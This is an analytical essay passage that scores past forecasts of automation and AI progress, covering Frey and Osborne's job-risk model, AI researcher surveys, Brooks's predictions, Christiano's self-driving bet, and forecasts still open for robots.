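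Frey and Osborne worked from O*NET, a US government database that rates the abilities each occupation requires. At a workshop, they and a group of machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, choosing the ones they felt surest about. They counted an occupation as automatable if current equipment could do its tasks given enough data, so their labels did not account for the shortage of data that later held back robot hands.

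A statistical model then extended the labels to 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne assumed that three bottlenecks would protect a job: handling things in irregular surroundings, creative intelligence and social intelligence. They measured these with nine O*NET ratings, including finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The model, a Gaussian process classifier, treats two occupations as alike to the degree

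similarity = exp(−*d*² ÷ 2ℓ²),

where *d* is the distance between their ratings and ℓ sets how quickly the likeness fades. An occupation close to those labelled automatable gets a high probability, and anything above 0.7 counts as high risk. So the model assumes that once machines can do one job, they can also do others that need similar amounts of dexterity, originality and social skill.

To check the model, Frey and Osborne trained it on half the labels and had it predict the rest. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the first higher about nine times in ten. This shows that the labels were consistent with the ratings, but the labels could still be wrong.

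A deeper problem with the ratings is that they describe what is hard for people. O*NET's scale for manual dexterity gives screwing in a light bulb as an example of a low level, packing oranges quickly as medium and open-heart surgery as high. Packing oranges may be very hard for a robot. The model gave restaurant cooks a 96% chance of being automatable and roofers 90%, but mathematicians and application developers less than 5% each. Since then AI has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics and learned to write software, while people still do nearly all the roofing. Of the three bottlenecks, handling objects has eased the least and originality has probably eased the most. Social skill is harder to judge, because a language model can negotiate in writing but much of caring for a patient is physical work.

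Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of American jobs were at high risk also depends on the cutoff and on whether risk is assessed for whole occupations or individual workers' jobs. Heavy truck drivers, with an estimated 79% chance of automation, fell in the high-risk group, and delivery drivers, at 69%, just missed it. In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn redid the estimate for the OECD with data on what individual workers do, and put only 9% of American jobs at high risk. Their figure was lower because many people in high-risk occupations also spend time on tasks that are hard to automate. It isn't an independent assessment of the technology, though, because it builds on Frey and Osborne's estimates.

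The number of Americans driving heavy trucks rose by roughly a quarter in the ten years after Frey and Osborne's paper. This does not refute the paper, which estimated what would become technically possible and did not predict how many jobs would disappear. But for the same reason, very little could have proved it wrong by now.

### Laundry, running and wiring a house

Surveys of AI researchers are easier to score because they ask about specific tasks. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, has led four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The questions have barely changed, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

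Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told respondents to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year by choosing to, so a task can be feasible before anyone has demonstrated it. For an occupation, the standard is that unaided machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone adopts them.

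The table gives the dates by which researchers saw a 50% chance of each outcome. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) is the source of the dates for trucks in 2016, and *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) is the source of those in the 2030s.

| Task | 2016 round | 2023 round | Position in December 2026 |
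|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee | About 2022 | By 2033 | No published result at that speed |
| Beat the fastest people over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | About 2028 | 2030s | Feasible |
| Do a truck driver's job | 2027 | 2030s | Driverless on some freeway routes |
| Wire a new house | Not asked | About 2040 | Not feasible, as far as anyone has shown |

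The first laundry forecast was too early. Gobano's robot folds towels at 68% of a worker's output, and shirts are harder. Even if a laboratory matched a store employee tomorrow, the task would count as feasible under the definition only from about December 2025, almost four years after the predicted date. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that three researchers asked in 2019 gave a median of five more years, or until 2024. Three answers are weak evidence, but these researchers thought laundry folding was still about as far away as the 2016 respondents had.

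Robots became fast runners sooner than researchers had forecast. The robot that won Beijing's half-marathon in April 2026 averaged just under 12 minutes for each 5 kilometers, faster than the men's 5-kilometer road record of 12:49. The researchers' 2016 forecast was at least two years too late, and their 2023 forecast was further off because it moved the date into the 2030s.

The order in which respondents expected machines to master tasks is more revealing than any single date. In 2023 they expected machines to be able to wire a house in 17 years, prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals in 22, and solve long-standing mathematical problems in 27. AI did both kinds of mathematics within about three years, but no robot has wired a house. Like Frey and Osborne, the respondents seem to have ranked tasks partly by how much training a person needs to do them.

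### What the wording does to the dates

The best-known results of these surveys are estimates of when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, or of when every occupation will be fully automatable. The two should arrive at about the same time. The figures for 2024 come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), because the researchers didn't publish that round until September 2026.

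| Round | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. One suggestion they make is that people think of physical work when they consider occupations but not when they consider tasks. Before the question on all occupations, respondents also considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one by one, which may have brought practical obstacles to mind. If the first explanation is right, the later dates are closer to what researchers believe about robots.

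Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, respondents who were asked to name a year for a given probability gave a date 17 years away for a 50% chance that machines could do every task, while the date was 34 years away among those asked for the probability by a given year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that the published dates depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

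The sample may also be skewed, perhaps in both directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field. But researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, according to Portfolio, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the organizers find names. Only about 10% of those invited in 2024 replied. Because the wording stayed nearly the same between rounds, the change in the forecast dates is more trustworthy than the dates themselves. Since 2022, the dates have moved earlier.

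### The economists' safe tasks

Susskind lists several tasks besides driving that he says economists wrongly thought were safe from automation. Two of them, legal writing and medical diagnosis, come from the 2003 paper by Autor and colleagues. His counterexamples are software that drafts legal documents and a Stanford system that matched dermatologists at judging photographs of skin cancer. For taking orders and waiting tables, from a 2013 paper by Autor and David Dorn, he cites 100,000 ordering tablets in two American restaurant chains. For identifying a bird from a glimpse, which Autor thought safe in 2015, he cites a bird identification app.

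The counterexamples are convincing for tasks that consist of handling information, but weaker for physical tasks. A tablet takes the order and the payment, but a person still carries the plates and clears the table. The driverless vehicles of 2005 couldn't have carried a passenger through a city.

Susskind was also looking for mistakes, so his list can't show how often the economists were right. The 2003 paper has been right so far about janitorial work, for example, since people still do most of the cleaning 23 years later. A fair score would have to cover every task the economists called safe.

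### Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Brooks published dated predictions on January 1, 2018, and has graded them every year since. He usually predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. He assumed that a laboratory success takes a long time to become a product, for the same reasons that underlie his four time scales.

| Prediction | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
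| A widely accepted "next big thing" in AI after deep learning | 2023 (and by 2027) | Large language models, 2023 |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops | 2021 | Waymo opened to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
| The same, but picking up and dropping off anywhere within an area | 2032 | Waymo, by 2024 |
| Laboratory robot that carries a parcel from a van into a house | 2025 | None by January 2026 |
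| Laboratory robot that gets around almost any US home, including steps | 2026 | None by January 2026 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo in 15 areas at the end of 2026 |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 (and by 2040) | Open |

Brooks concludes that his predictions held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. That seems right for robots in homes. He expected more progress than he has seen, and he now doubts that any delivery robot will regularly manage the last ten yards this decade.

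Brooks's taxi forecast is the disputed one. He acknowledges that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" what he predicted for 2032, eight years early, but doesn't count this as a miss because remote staff help the cars. Ruling out remote help fits what self-driving meant in 2018, so he isn't adding a condition after the fact. But the definition used for the other cases here counts a taxi service with remote help as a regular service, so his date was about eight years too late. He also wrote in January 2026 that the cars were believed to need help every few miles, much more often than California's later data suggest.

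The form of his predictions also favors him. A prediction that something will arrive "no earlier than 2025" can be wrong only if it arrives before then, so a forecaster who picks very late dates will score well without knowing much. Predictions that also give a "by" date are much more informative, but he made few of those about robots.

Recent evidence already counts somewhat against his newer views. In January 2026 he wrote that only Waymo and Zoox would determine whether driverless cars succeed in the United States, and that Tesla was not on a path to a real service. Tesla's registered fleet of autonomous vehicles in Texas has grown quickly since then.

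Brooks's forecasts have held up much better than the industry's. He keeps a chart of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none has come true. Even if a few were counted as correct because of Waymo, the executives' record would still be poor.

### A lost bet on ten cities

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, lost money betting on self-driving cars. Early in 2016 he bet at even odds that people would be able to hail one in ten American cities by July 2023, and he later made about a dozen similar bets. In April 2016, after 10 to 20 hours of research, he put the chance at 60%, but by 2018 his estimate had fallen below 50%. By the deadline, only Phoenix clearly qualified.

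Engineers were apparently much more cautious in private than executives were in public. Nearly everyone he asked thought 50% was too high, and the three people who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy.

In hindsight, Christiano thought he should have said 30% to 40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. The outcome is weak evidence about which probability was right, because a miss is only 1.75 times as likely if the true chance was 30% as if it was 60% (0.7 ÷ 0.4), and a dozen bets on one event still count as one observation. In July 2023 he made a new forecast, with a median of two and a half years until the public could hail a driverless car in ten of the 50 largest cities. Waymo reached its tenth area in February 2026, very close to that median. A strict judge would wait some months longer before counting the forecast as met, since several of those areas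 admitted only invited riders at first and Orlando is not among the 50 largest cities. The original bet would have needed about ten years instead of seven to succeed.

He concluded that, for AI in general, the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is larger than it looks from outside. He gave slightly more weight to skeptical expectations, but still put about a 30% chance on AI being as economically important as cheap simulations of human experts by July 2033.

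He also argued against treating driving as typical, because a driver has to make a long series of quick judgments without checking them, and safety depends on how the driver handles rare situations, whereas a programmer can write tests and reconsider. He therefore expected the need for reliability to delay automated programming less than it had delayed automated driving. This forecast has held up well. In March 2026, OpenAI's researchers were already handing work to agents that completed fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, a success rate too low for running a taxi service.

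### Too slow for software, too fast for robots?

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Only company leaders were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. What they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18.

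Todd included his own mistaken forecast from August 2025, that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd says he had expected the faster progress since 2024 to slow partway back to the old trend. He had also misjudged benchmark scores near zero, where going from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. The December 2024 survey of researchers was further off. Its median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, and AI solved one in September 2026.

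Not every forecast was too slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly right on benchmarks related to AI research. Those forecasters were unusually bullish, and half expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030. They still underestimated revenue, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Some forecasts were too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimate that events have moved at about 75% of the pace in their own scenario of very rapid progress, up from an earlier estimate of 65%.

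Forecasts were still too low in 2026. In a survey that began on April 20, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked for the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median answers of experts, superforecasters and the public were all between 3 and 3.5 hours. According to Todd, a model had reached 3 hours in April.

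Todd's scoring covers only tasks that AI does on a computer and measures of AI's use and revenue. For physical tasks, the larger errors were mostly in the opposite direction, with progress coming later than forecast. Laundry folding is at least four years late by the survey's standard, driverless taxis took ten years instead of seven to reach Christiano's ten cities, and nearly all the executives' dates for self-driving cars were missed. The contrast is sharpest between company leaders, with events running up to a year behind the forecasts of those in AI and as much as seven years and counting behind the forecasts of those in driving.

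In two clear exceptions, running robots arrived sooner than researchers predicted, and driverless taxis that pick people up anywhere arrived sooner than Brooks predicted. Running needed a good learned controller and strong motors, and a fall during a race does little harm. The taxis needed far more reliability, but remote helpers let Waymo open before its software could drive without help. Brooks's definition ruled out such helpers. Forecasters were most overoptimistic when a machine had to match a person's speed or reliability at the whole job, without a person to step in.

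### Forecasts still open

The next few years will test some much bolder claims about robots, and some cautious ones.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Head of a humanoid company, quoted by Brooks | Humanoids in 10% of US households | By 2030 |
| Aurora | 30,000 driverless trucks | By 2030 |
| Brooks | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 |
| Brooks | Robot dexterity still "pathetic" beside human hands | Beyond 2036 |
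| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Even chance that machines can do a truck driver's job | 2030s |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Even chance that a robot can wire a new house | About 2040 |

The household forecast is the least plausible. Ten percent of American households is about 13 million, while companies sold roughly 7,000 humanoids worldwide for industrial and professional use in 2025. From that base, sales would have to more than quadruple every year through 2030, with every robot going to an American home. Even if factories could grow that fast, the robots would have to be worth buying almost immediately, but Figure's latest model completes 56% of whole chores in unfamiliar homes.

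Brooks will probably be right about the 50 cities, but by a smaller margin than he expected. In January he noted that Waymo planned to go from five cities to ten in 2026 and would then have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. Waymo reached 15 areas, so it now needs to grow a little more than threefold. It needs even less growth than that if measured by cities, because one service area can cover several of the 100 biggest, as the one around Phoenix does.

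The date for house wiring is the hardest to judge. An electrician threads flexible cable through tight spaces in walls that differ from house to house, work that combines much of what robots do worst. The same researchers were too optimistic about laundry, which is easier, so 2040 could be too early. But they answered in 2023, before general robot models had folded a shirt on an unfamiliar arm and before AI was doing much research of its own. If AI speeds up robotics research as it has sped up mathematics, the forecast could be too late by many years.
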